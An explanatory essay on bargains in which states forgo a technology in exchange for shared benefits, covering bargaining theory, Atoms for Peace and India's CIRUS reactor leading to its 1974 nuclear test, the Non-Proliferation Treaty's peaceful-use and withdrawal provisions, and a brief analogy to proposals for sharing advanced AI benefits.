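# Offering Outsiders a Share of the Benefits in Exchange for Technological Restraint

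## What outsiders are offered and what they give up

In a restraint bargain, a state forgoes a technology in exchange for benefits. The best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a claim to civilian nuclear technology. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, has a fund that helps developing countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that the leading states share the gains from the most advanced systems with states that accept limits on developing their own. The political scientist William Spaniel calls the nuclear version a "butter-for-bombs" agreement, which *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes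 as one state making concessions to dissuade another from building the bomb.

Each such bargain has a provider, the state or coalition that supplies the benefit, and a recipient, the outside state that accepts the restraint in return. Suppose the provider offers a power reactor and a steady supply of fuel, and the recipient promises not to build plants that could make bomb material. The promise must specify what the recipient gives up, since nuclear technology includes hospital isotopes as well as warheads. The two sides also need a way to check compliance. For nuclear material, they use safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect diversion to weapons. If the recipient breaks its promise, the provider can stop shipping fuel, but it cannot easily take back the reactor and cannot take back the operators' training at all.

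*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) outlines a scheme for AI with the same parts. The United States and its allies would share the benefits of advanced systems, partly to compensate other members for the burden of safety rules and limits on proliferation. The scheme would check compliance through inspections, peer review and monitoring of large computing providers. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced AI hardware and software.

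### Rewards and punishments

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), Baldwin defined a reward as an improvement on what the recipient already expected, and a punishment as a loss measured from the same baseline. A bonus of $100 is no reward to a man who was expecting $200. The baseline also changes over time. Fuel shipments that looked generous in the first year are part of the recipient's energy plan by the tenth, and stopping them then works as a penalty. *Rewarding in International Law* (van Aaken and Simsek, 2021) describes this effect for treaty benefits in general. A provider can also shift the baseline on purpose. Baldwin's example is a man who rocks a boat and offers to stop if his companion will row. Economic sanctions that a government imposes and later offers to lift have the same structure.

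In simple accounting, as Baldwin noted, refusing a demand costs a state the same whether it loses a $100 reward or incurs a $100 penalty. Promises and threats differ in when the provider pays, which is mostly when a promise succeeds or a threat fails. If twenty states might develop a dangerous technology and all hold back, a provider that relied on threats has nothing to carry out, while one that relied on rewards owes twenty payments, some to governments that would never have started a programme. Baldwin inferred that threats suit cases where most would comply anyway, and that rewards make more sense where compliance is unlikely.

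It may make sense to pay only the states that would otherwise go ahead, but they are hard to identify because other governments can pretend to be among them. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations* compares the two instruments in game-theoretic models and finds that a target offered rewards can bluff to extort a larger inducement, while a target facing sanctions can feign resolve to deter coercion. In these models, sanctions serve the state using them at least as well as rewards when everyone's preferences are known, but rewards can do better when preferences are hidden. Benson (2012) modelled the nuclear case with two kinds of aspirant, a "normal" one that gains little from nuclear weapons and a "motivated" one that badly wants them. The government trying to stop the programme cannot tell which it faces. An offer large enough for the motivated kind overpays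 the normal kind, and a smaller offer does not stop the motivated kind. Benson concluded that inducements can work under some circumstances, and it seems hard to say much more in general.

### When a recipient accepts

The recipient's side of the decision fits in one line. It accepts when

p × B ≥ V − C − S

Here B is the value of the promised benefit to the recipient, and p is the probability that the provider delivers it. V is the value of the recipient's own programme, C is its cost, and S is the expected punishment for building, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. The left side is the recipient's expected gain from holding back, and the right side is its expected gain from building.

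If V = 10, C = 4 and S = 2, building is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so a benefit that the recipient regards as certain must be worth at least 4. If the recipient thinks the provider has only an even chance of delivering, the benefit must be worth at least 8, twice as much for the same restraint. Such a provider may do better to improve its credibility than to increase its offer, since raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the required benefit from 8 to 5.

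Each extra unit of expected punishment lowers the required p × B by one unit, so at even odds the provider can promise two fewer units of benefit. Once S reaches 6, the right side is zero and no reward is necessary. The same holds if the programme is so expensive that C alone is at least as large as V. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, found the same three cases in a bargaining game with no fixed end. A credible threat of preventive war deters building without payment, and so does a high enough cost. When neither applies, the state that stands to lose power offers concessions "commensurate with the value of the program", and the potential builder accepts at once. Both gain because the recipient does not spend C on weapons, and the two can divide that saving.

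S should include only the punishment that the recipient can avoid by complying. A government that expects sanctions or an attack whatever it does has no reason to comply because of the threat, so a threat works only if the government also believes that the provider won't carry it out if it complies. V can include security as well as money. A government that thinks only the weapon prevents an invasion may put V so high that no plausible package of reactors and loans will match it, and the provider then has to offer something that addresses the government's security. The provider will offer a benefit only if it values the restraint more than what it gives up.

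### Two promises, each hard to believe

The inequality describes a single decision, but the parties have to keep the bargain for years. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and the other foresees this. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) made the idea central to the study of international conflict. In his account, a deal can fail even when the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly and bear no special ill will, because no higher authority can enforce it and circumstances will change what each government wants to do.

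If the provider pays the whole benefit at signing, the recipient keeps it whether or not it holds back. On the numbers above, the recipient then gains nothing more by holding back and 4 by building, so it builds. Stafford and Trager (2022) made this objection to lump-sum payments in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races. They argued that once the trailing state has the money, it can continue the race.

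To guard against cheating, a provider can deliver the benefits in instalments and stop if the recipient breaks the agreement. Van Aaken and Simsek distinguish rewards for entering a treaty from rewards for complying with it, and only rewards for compliance let the provider influence later behaviour. They cite Croatia, which applied to join the European Union in February 2003. The Union refused to open negotiations until Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Talks began in October 2005, after the tribunal's prosecutors confirmed Croatia's cooperation, and Croatia became a member in July 2013. Withholding a large reward for a decade can evidently change a government's behaviour. It helped that the Union could check whether Croatia had handed over suspects and documents, which is easier than finding out whether a state has a hidden laboratory.

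With instalments, however, the provider becomes the one that may break the deal, because it can stop paying. In Spaniel's model it keeps paying because the recipient would otherwise start building, which works only while the recipient still can. Suppose the deal requires the recipient to dismantle its laboratories, and its engineers find other work, so that the cost of a programme rises from 4 to 8. Building is now worth 10 − 8 − 2 = 0, and the provider can end the payments without consequence. A recipient that expects this will set p low from the start and either demand more or refuse the deal. Stafford and Trager describe the same difficulty in a technology race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep buying off the laggard, and the laggard knows this when they negotiate. The abstract of Spaniel's talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI, 2016) lists the expectation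 of losing the ability to build among the main reasons states acquire nuclear weapons even though a mutually acceptable settlement exists.

Providers also default for more mundane reasons. A new government may dislike its predecessor's deal, or a legislature may decline to fund it. O'Keefe lists money among the persistent problems of multilateral arms control. The recipient has to account for all of this in p, and it usually knows less about the provider's domestic politics than it would like.

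### Latent capability and the kind of benefit

A recipient's latent capability is the knowledge, people, equipment and materials that would let it quickly build the technology it gave up if the deal collapsed and it chose to do so. A rapid move from latent capability to the technology itself is called a breakout. Many states have had latent capability without attempting a breakout. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset covering 1939 to 2012 and found that 31 countries had the capacity to build nuclear weapons, compared with the nine that observers believe have them today.

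Latent capability therefore does not show an intention to build, but it does change the terms of a bargain by lowering C. It can also lower S, because a short breakout leaves other states less time to notice and respond. This partly helps the recipient, whose ability to restart keeps the provider delivering benefits. But the provider has to rely on a promise that the recipient could break quickly, and a cautious provider will want closer inspection as the recipient becomes more capable.

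The benefit itself can change this balance. Some benefits substitute for the forgone technology by meeting the same need without bringing the recipient any closer to having it. A defence guarantee may do this for a state that wants the bomb for protection, as may an ozone-safe refrigerant for a country giving up one that damages the ozone layer. Other benefits overlap with the forgone technology because they draw on the same knowledge, people, equipment or materials. In the earlier example, a benefit worth 5, delivered with certainty, is comfortably above the 4 required. But if that benefit is a facility that also cuts the cost of a weapons programme from 4 to 2, the value of building rises to 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. This is more than the benefit is worth, so the recipient now has good reason to break the agreement. O'Keefe has a similar worry about AI, that a recipient might defect and still keep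 the shared chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system).

Nuclear power is the standard case of overlap because the same processes produce reactor fuel and bomb material. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, gives 3 to 5 per cent as the usual level for power reactors and 90 per cent as weapons grade. Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than those percentages suggest. At 4 per cent, one atom in 25 is uranium-235, so the plant has already removed about 115 of the 139 other atoms that accompanied each one, ignoring losses, and similar equipment can remove most of the remaining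 24. The second route to bomb material is plutonium, which forms in the reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel, and a state can then use it in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel at home, if it buys its fuel abroad and leaves the spent fuel alone. It therefore matters a great deal which parts of the fuel cycle a provider shares. Engineers still gain experience from a reactor that runs on imported fuel, and its spent fuel still contains plutonium, but an enrichment plant brings a country much closer to being able to make a weapon. RSIS points out that Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and argues that a government's intentions deserve more attention than its equipment.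 That is fair for those five, but a restraint bargain also has to hold under later governments, whose intentions nobody can examine when it is signed.

In Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states divide territory in successive rounds, and the territory each holds in one round determines its odds of winning a war in the next. If those odds change smoothly with territory, the states can always find a concession that both prefer to fighting. If a small gain produces a sudden jump, as when a state gets across a river that had protected its neighbour, bargaining can fail and lead to war, because the stronger state cannot commit to not demanding more. By analogy, reactor training adds to latent capability a little at a time, while a working enrichment plant is closer to a river crossing. But in the same model, a long run of small, individually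 acceptable concessions can also leave the weaker state with almost nothing if modest gains in territory have a large effect on the odds of victory.

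## Atoms for Peace and India's reactor, 1953–1974

After the Second World War, the United States tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the American programme secret and effectively banned nuclear exports. A State Department study of the same year, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, warned that work on atomic power and bombs was largely "interchangeable and interdependent", and proposed an international authority to manage nuclear activities everywhere. Peter Lavoy (2003), in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, recounts that the plan failed because the American version would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working, which the Soviet Union refused to accept. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain did in 1952.

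In April 1952 President Truman appointed a panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to suggest a new course, according to the lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). The panel reported in January 1953. It concluded that the two sides had made so much bomb material that nobody could verify a disarmament agreement, according to Weiss (2010) in *India and the NPT*. It recommended telling the public about the danger and negotiating limits on weapons. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, feared that a warning alone would frighten people without offering a solution, so he combined it with a proposal for peaceful uses of atomic energy.

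### What Eisenhower proposed

In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, delivered to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity generation in poor regions. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but he saw a great advantage in being able to start without agreement on worldwide inspection, the issue on which earlier talks had broken down.

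Under this plan the nuclear powers accepted the restraint, since they could no longer use the material they put in the bank for weapons. Eisenhower asked nothing of the countries that would receive the material. Yet he warned in the same speech that the knowledge of how to build weapons would eventually spread to other nations, "possibly all others".

The bank never became significant. By Weiss's account, the Soviet Union pledged little material and had no intention of giving more. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office. When the IAEA was founded in 1957, its work consisted of technical support and safeguards.

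### From a bank to bilateral deals

Officials in Washington knew the agency would take years to set up, and they began sharing nuclear technology without it. In August 1954 Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to allow exports to any country that promised not to use them for weapons. In March 1955 Eisenhower directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American programme, to supply friendly nations with limited amounts of nuclear material and to help them build power reactors.

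The Cold War explains much of the haste. According to Lavoy, American officials expected the Soviet Union to start offering civilian nuclear help soon, and feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world if the United States had nothing to offer. They also wanted continued access to foreign uranium, and American companies hoped to dominate a future market for power stations. Preventing the spread of weapons was only one of several aims, and the others made it hard for the United States to withhold its help.

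The programme grew quickly. The United States opened a school for foreign nuclear scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, and declassified hundreds of studies. It signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries, starting with Turkey and Israel, and sent dozens of countries research reactors and materials. About 2,500 people attended a United Nations conference on peaceful uses in Geneva in August 1955, where French scientists revealed how to extract plutonium. Weiss estimates that more than a thousand Indian scientists took part in American nuclear energy research between 1955 and 1974. Lavoy puts American loans and grants to India under the programme at more than $93 million over roughly the same period.

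### What recipients promised

In return, recipients pledged peaceful use. American policy also "ordinarily" required countries receiving American reactors or fissile material to send the used fuel back for processing, keep accounts of their material, allow inspections and eventually accept IAEA safeguards. Sending back the fuel mattered most because it removed the plutonium from the country. But Lavoy found that American officials did not enforce these rules strictly and that other suppliers asked for less.

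Exporting states carried out the first inspections, and the IAEA took over only gradually, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The agency's first safeguards system dates from 1961. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) describes it as partial and controversial. It covered only research reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, and the agency needed a country's formal consent to appoint an inspector there. The Soviet Union, India and some other developing countries had opposed even these limited safeguards.

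India had already helped narrow the agency's powers. When governments negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956, the United States wanted the agency to limit how much plutonium each country could keep for civilian use. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, objected to a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots" under the agency's control. The final text let countries keep the plutonium they produced. India also won an exemption from safeguards for natural uranium, the fuel it planned to use.

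In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, told a State Department official that without effective international controls even India would turn to weapons once it could produce plutonium. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, reports that the CIA was considering that possibility by 1958. Lavoy nevertheless writes that American officials never suspected Bhabha of trying to make weapons, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

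### How India got its reactor

Canada agreed to build India a research reactor modelled on its own NRX reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. India named it CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, with "US" added for the American contribution. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, summarised in the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, labour and local materials. Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, and provided training and technical experts. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a campaign paper against Canadian reactor exports, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as foreign aid. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The two governments agreed to negotiate the fuel supply later.

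CIRUS needed heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow its neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. Heavy water absorbs very few neutrons, so the reactor could run on natural uranium. India could therefore make fuel from its own uranium without an enrichment plant or a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. The United States sold India 10 tons of heavy water. Lavoy dates the sale to February 1955, but a State Department cable (Schneider 1974, in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*) dates the agreement to 1956. India agreed to use the heavy water for research into, and use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes", but the sale came with no safeguards. The American rule on returning used fuel, as Lavoy describes it, did not apply either, because the United States had supplied neither the reactor nor the uranium.

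Canada tried to add controls when it negotiated the fuel supply. The US State Department's secret memorandum *Safeguards* (1960) records what the Canadian diplomat Harry Williamson revealed about the result. In a letter of 6 February 1960, Canada offered up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records, carry out its own inspections and check the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together, and the audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel.

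Since the reactor would burn Canadian and Indian fuel together, nobody could tell which plutonium had come from which. The letter acknowledged this and gave India the option of setting aside an equivalent amount for Canada to buy. If the reactor made 10 kilograms of plutonium and half came from Canadian fuel, for example, the auditors would look for 5 kilograms, and any 5 would do. The 1956 pledge still applied to the reactor as a whole, but Canada had no means of checking what happened to the rest. (The Carnegie Endowment (2006) credits the United States with half of the first fuel load. The memorandum mentions only Canadian and Indian fuel.)

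The American official told Williamson he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. Williamson said off the record that he also disagreed with the terms. By his account, Canada had become so "enmeshed" in the project that it had to accept whatever terms it could get. If it refused, India could finish the reactor alone and load it entirely with Indian fuel, and the Canadians feared that a failure would damage their country's reputation. Canada had delivered most of the benefit before it settled the inspection terms, and walking away at that point would have hurt Canada at least as much as India. CIRUS started up in July 1960.

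### From spent fuel to the 1974 test

India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to recover the plutonium, and Vitro International, an American company, did design work for it. An American satellite photographed the plant and the reactor in February 1966. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this kind makes up to about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at its full 40 megawatts for 300 days a year, CIRUS could therefore make up to about 12 kilograms annually, enough for more than one bomb.

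India's leaders had long kept open the option of building a bomb. In 1960, Weiss reports, Prime Minister Nehru asked Bhabha in front of an American businessman how long it would take to build one. Bhabha estimated a year, and Nehru told him not to do it until instructed. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Bhabha then argued publicly for a deterrent and persuaded Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, to agree to pursue a "peaceful nuclear explosive" as a compromise.

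Canadian inspectors became uneasy in June 1968 when they found fuel that had spent only a short time in the reactor, according to declassified documents reported by Firstpost, an Indian news site. Fuel that stays in longer makes more electricity in a power station, but its plutonium accumulates other isotopes that make it less suitable for bombs. Early removal can therefore be a sign of interest in weapons. The National Security Archive's *Canada "Unsettled" by 1968 Discovery that India Might be Developing "Nuclear Device"* adds that India insisted on its freedom to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

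Around the autumn of 1970, Canada stopped receiving statistics on India's plutonium production. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In October the United States told India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes these episodes and a range of mistaken forecasts. In early 1972 the head of Canada's atomic energy company saw "no chance" of a test while India's current leaders remained in office. That August, American intelligence agencies put the odds that India had decided to test at roughly even. The historian George Perkovich, whom the Archive cites, thinks that intensive work on the components had begun that spring and that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved final preparations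 in September.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded an atomic bomb made from materials it had imported for peaceful purposes.

India maintained that it had kept its word, because a peaceful nuclear explosion was still a peaceful use. This argument was more plausible then than it sounds now. American and Soviet officials in the 1960s still hoped that nuclear explosions would have civilian benefits, and the pledges of the 1950s did not mention explosions. In its 1970 warning, the United States gave its own interpretation, which India had never accepted. Indian officials had also spoken openly of studying peaceful explosions, and Schneider wrote on the day of the test that he found "no dissimulation" in their statements.

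A nuclear explosive for digging a harbour can also destroy a city, so a pledge that allowed such devices could not prevent India from acquiring the bomb. Raja Ramanna, who helped lead the project, conceded in 1997 that the test had not been "all that peaceful". The suppliers had relied on a requirement that the work be for peaceful purposes, but a ban on all explosive devices would have left much less to argue about.

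Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union took over as supplier. In 1978 the United States limited its nuclear exports to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and American fuel shipments to India's power reactors at Tarapur soon ended.

### How much of the capability came from abroad

The plutonium route depended heavily on foreign help. Canada supplied the reactor's design, the imported equipment and part of the fuel, and trained Indian technicians at Chalk River. The heavy water and some of the design work for the reprocessing plant were American. India built the plant, made the rest of the fuel, and developed the explosive device. It had the beginnings of a programme before any of this help arrived. Bhabha had proposed a nuclear research institute in 1944, a year before the first atomic test, and India passed its own atomic energy law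 in 1948.

About three quarters of the American loans and grants went to Tarapur, for which American officials had insisted on international safeguards. The heavy water for CIRUS was a small sale by comparison, but it mattered more because it went into the reactor that produced the plutonium for the bomb. In the acceptance inequality, the help with CIRUS reduced C, the cost of a weapons programme. It also left S, the expected punishment, uncertain, because India could argue that a test broke no promise.

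### Whether the programme spread the bomb

Weiss (2003) concluded in *Atoms for Peace* that the programme had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. His later history of the Indian case names four contributions: the scientists' training, the heavy water, the reprocessing design and the help with Tarapur. He also quotes Homi Sethna, a leader of the Indian weapons effort, who called the initial cooperation agreement the "bedrock" of the country's nuclear programme. Sethna was speaking of the nuclear programme as a whole, so his remark does not show how much sooner India got the bomb.

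Lavoy agrees with Weiss that the programme helped India and Pakistan towards the bomb, but considers this account incomplete. He credits Atoms for Peace with the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, and regards the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of the programme. He thinks these controls stopped attempts to divert civilian technology in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number has stayed in single digits. But Lavoy also writes that the United States increased interest in nuclear research in Argentina and Brazil, which had no programmes before. If so, safeguards in those two countries partly contained a problem that the same policy had helped to create.

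Defenders also doubt that secrecy would have worked for long. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2003) accepts that the programme spread nuclear knowledge faster, but argues that more countries would have gained that knowledge anyway, probably without a framework of rules. This is persuasive for basic reactor physics, which a capable scientific community could work out for itself, but less so for a finished reactor and several tons of heavy water. American officials thought that the Soviet Union would supply India if they did not. According to the National Security Archive, however, Moscow was careful to sell India only safeguarded technology, so a Soviet reactor might have come with stricter terms than the Canadian one.

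Some critics overstate the case. An essay in the magazine Persuasion lists Britain and Russia among the countries that exploited peaceful nuclear projects to make bombs, although both had tested weapons before Eisenhower's speech. India is a much stronger example, since the path from imported equipment to explosion is well documented. Even there, the help probably had more effect on the bomb's timing and cost than on India's desire for it, which owed a good deal to China. A single case cannot show how often civilian aid has this effect, so researchers have turned to statistics covering many countries.

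The suppliers did learn from CIRUS. Williamson predicted in 1960 that Canada would not repeat its mistake. In 1971, an agreement between the IAEA, Canada and India placed Canada's next reactor project in India, the Rajasthan power station, under IAEA safeguards. But Weiss (2017), in *Safeguards and the NPT*, thought that the institutions meant to separate civilian technology from weapons had proved inadequate.

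### Bringing back the fuel

Many of the research reactors that the two superpowers exported ran on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235. This fuel allows a small reactor to produce an intense supply of neutrons, but at the higher enrichments a state could also use it in a bomb without enriching it further. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the United States distributed more than 25 tons of it to 30 countries under Atoms for Peace and related programmes, and that the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons. The IAEA's working figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form, so the American exports alone could have supplied as many as a thousand bombs.

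The supplier states later set out to recover this material by helping reactor operators convert to fuel enriched below 20 per cent and shipping the highly enriched fuel back to the country it came from. *Nonproliferation Lessons Learned*, a speech on the website New Paradigms Forum, counts this effort among the successes of nonproliferation policy. The effort was far from complete in about 2013, when Nuclear Engineering International put the world's remaining civilian stock, including material that had never been exported, at nearly 100 metric tons. Recovering enriched fuel would not have stopped India, because CIRUS ran on natural uranium and India made the plutonium itself.

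## The peaceful-use bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India could claim that its 1974 test broke no promise, because its suppliers had asked only for peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to sign, had already ruled out this defence for the states that joined it. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them or "other nuclear explosive devices", even for peaceful work such as digging harbours. Eisenhower's programme had relied on dozens of separate agreements, whereas the treaty offered the same terms to every state without nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it in July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. By the end of that year it had 57 members, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), and it now has 191.

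### What each side promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Any other country with nuclear weapons must give them up to join. South Africa dismantled about half a dozen before joining in 1991.

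*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), sets out most of the bargain in six articles. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help making them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. Canada's terms for CIRUS would not have met this export requirement.

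Article IV contains the promise of civilian technology. Article V dates from a time when engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for excavation. Under it, non-nuclear members should get the benefits of such explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development. This would have been an almost perfect substitute for the forgone technology, since a member could have had a harbour excavated without handling the device. The hoped-for uses never materialised, and no member took up the offer. Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

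### What Article IV leaves open

The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination" if they comply with Articles I and II, but it does not oblige anyone to supply anything. In the second paragraph, all members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have a right to take part in it. Those "in a position to do so" must also help develop civilian uses elsewhere, especially in non-nuclear member states, with due consideration for poorer regions.

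Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing, and the wording is compatible with two readings. Governments that claim a right to both can point out that "production and use" is broad, and that Article III refers to trade in equipment for the "processing, use or production" of nuclear material. Governments that want to limit the two technologies reply that the right covers only peaceful activity, and that a general duty to facilitate exchange does not require the sale of any particular plant.

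The treaty does not define "manufacture". A member can build an enrichment plant, open it to inspectors and accumulate enriched uranium without clearly breaking Article II, although each step shortens the time it would need to build a weapon. Whether such work counts as permitted preparation or forbidden manufacture depends largely on intent, which inspectors cannot measure.

Article IV is just as vague about the size of the benefit. It gives no sum, price or schedule, and names nobody to decide whether a supplier has done enough. This makes it hard to accuse a provider of breaking its promise, and a government that refuses to sell a reactor can say that the sale was not "possible" in the circumstances. In the acceptance inequality, the recipient therefore has to guess B, the value of the benefit, as well as p, the chance of receiving it.

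### How the non-nuclear states got it

The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on civilian technology. The superpowers were mainly arguing about whether the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with its European allies. In November 1965 the United Nations General Assembly called for an "acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, which gave the non-nuclear states grounds to ask for something in return.

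The non-nuclear-weapon states wanted different things from the treaty. West Germany, Italy and Japan had nuclear industries, or expected to, and worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets and that the treaty would leave them dependent on the nuclear powers. Mexico, Nigeria and other developing countries wanted access to technology they could not yet produce.

The identical drafts that the superpowers presented in Geneva in August 1967 recognised the inalienable right and a right to take part in exchanges of information, but contained no duty to help. Mexico proposed such a duty the next month, and the draft of January 1968 included a softer version, under which states in a position to do so would "co-operate in contributing" to civilian development. In the last changes, made in May 1968 during debate at the General Assembly, the negotiators added the undertaking to facilitate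 exchange, extended the exchange to cover equipment and materials as well as information, and inserted the reference to developing areas. The preamble still reflects the earlier wording, referring only to the exchange of "scientific information".

The non-nuclear states thus won a real improvement in the text, but the record does not show that they would have refused to sign without it. Mexico, which pressed hardest for the duty to help, had already accepted the restraint by signing the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America.

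### Leaving with the technology

Article X allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are, but nobody has to approve its reasons.

The treaty has no provision on what happens to technology that a withdrawing state acquired as a member. The safeguards agreement that a non-nuclear member signs with the IAEA lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty. A state could therefore import equipment, train engineers and build an enrichment plant under inspection, then give three months' notice, leave, and keep the plant without those inspections. Suppliers can write a right to take back what they supplied into their contracts, as the United States does, but such a clause is difficult to enforce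 against a government that has just left the treaty.

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in 2003. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that withdrawal is rare, even among governments that regret joining, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to powerful states that might respond with sanctions or force. The treaty's three-month notice period may be too short to build a bomb, but it gives other states enough time to organise opposition.

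Iran is testing how much this deters. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second war in February 2026, during which a group of Iranian legislators introduced an urgent bill to leave the treaty, citing Article X. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, as saying that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from attack. He also said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. In late November, according to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026), the committee's chairman said parliament would pass such a law quickly once the country's top leadership decided to leave. The leadership had not made that decision.

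Rezaei's complaint is one-sided, since the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but it does show a limit of the bargain. The articles offer civilian technology and a promise to negotiate on disarmament, but no promise to defend a member, or even a specific promise not to bomb a reactor that inspectors are monitoring. If a government is interested in the bomb because it fears invasion, the civilian technology offered under Article IV does not address that fear.

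### How the IAEA delivers the benefit

Reactor sales and fuel contracts are commercial deals between governments and companies. Most developing countries receive their share of the benefits through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. A government proposes a project, and the agency supplies experts, training and equipment, usually with little cash changing hands.

Much of this has nothing to do with electricity. The agency helps hospitals set up radiotherapy for cancer, plant breeders use radiation to create new crop varieties, and hydrologists use isotopes to trace groundwater. In the 1990s, it helped eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a cattle disease, from the main island of Zanzibar by releasing males sterilized with radiation. The Vienna Group of Ten, mostly European states that submit joint papers on the treaty, counted 146 IAEA members that had taken part in technical cooperation,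 35 of them among the world's least developed countries. At the 2026 Review Conference, the United States proposed Project ASCENT to promote these non-power uses. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York worrying trends and remaining hopeful signs* counts this as a constructive step.

The IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund is small and depends on voluntary contributions, whereas members pay for safeguards mainly through compulsory contributions to the agency's regular budget. The agency sets a yearly target for the fund, which was between €90 million and €100 million in the mid-2020s, and suggests a share for each government. A large power reactor costs several billion euros. At €5 billion, a single reactor would use up the whole fund for about fifty years. Developing countries have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", but donors have preferred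 to keep their freedom to pay less, which makes the benefit less credible in the way that p describes.

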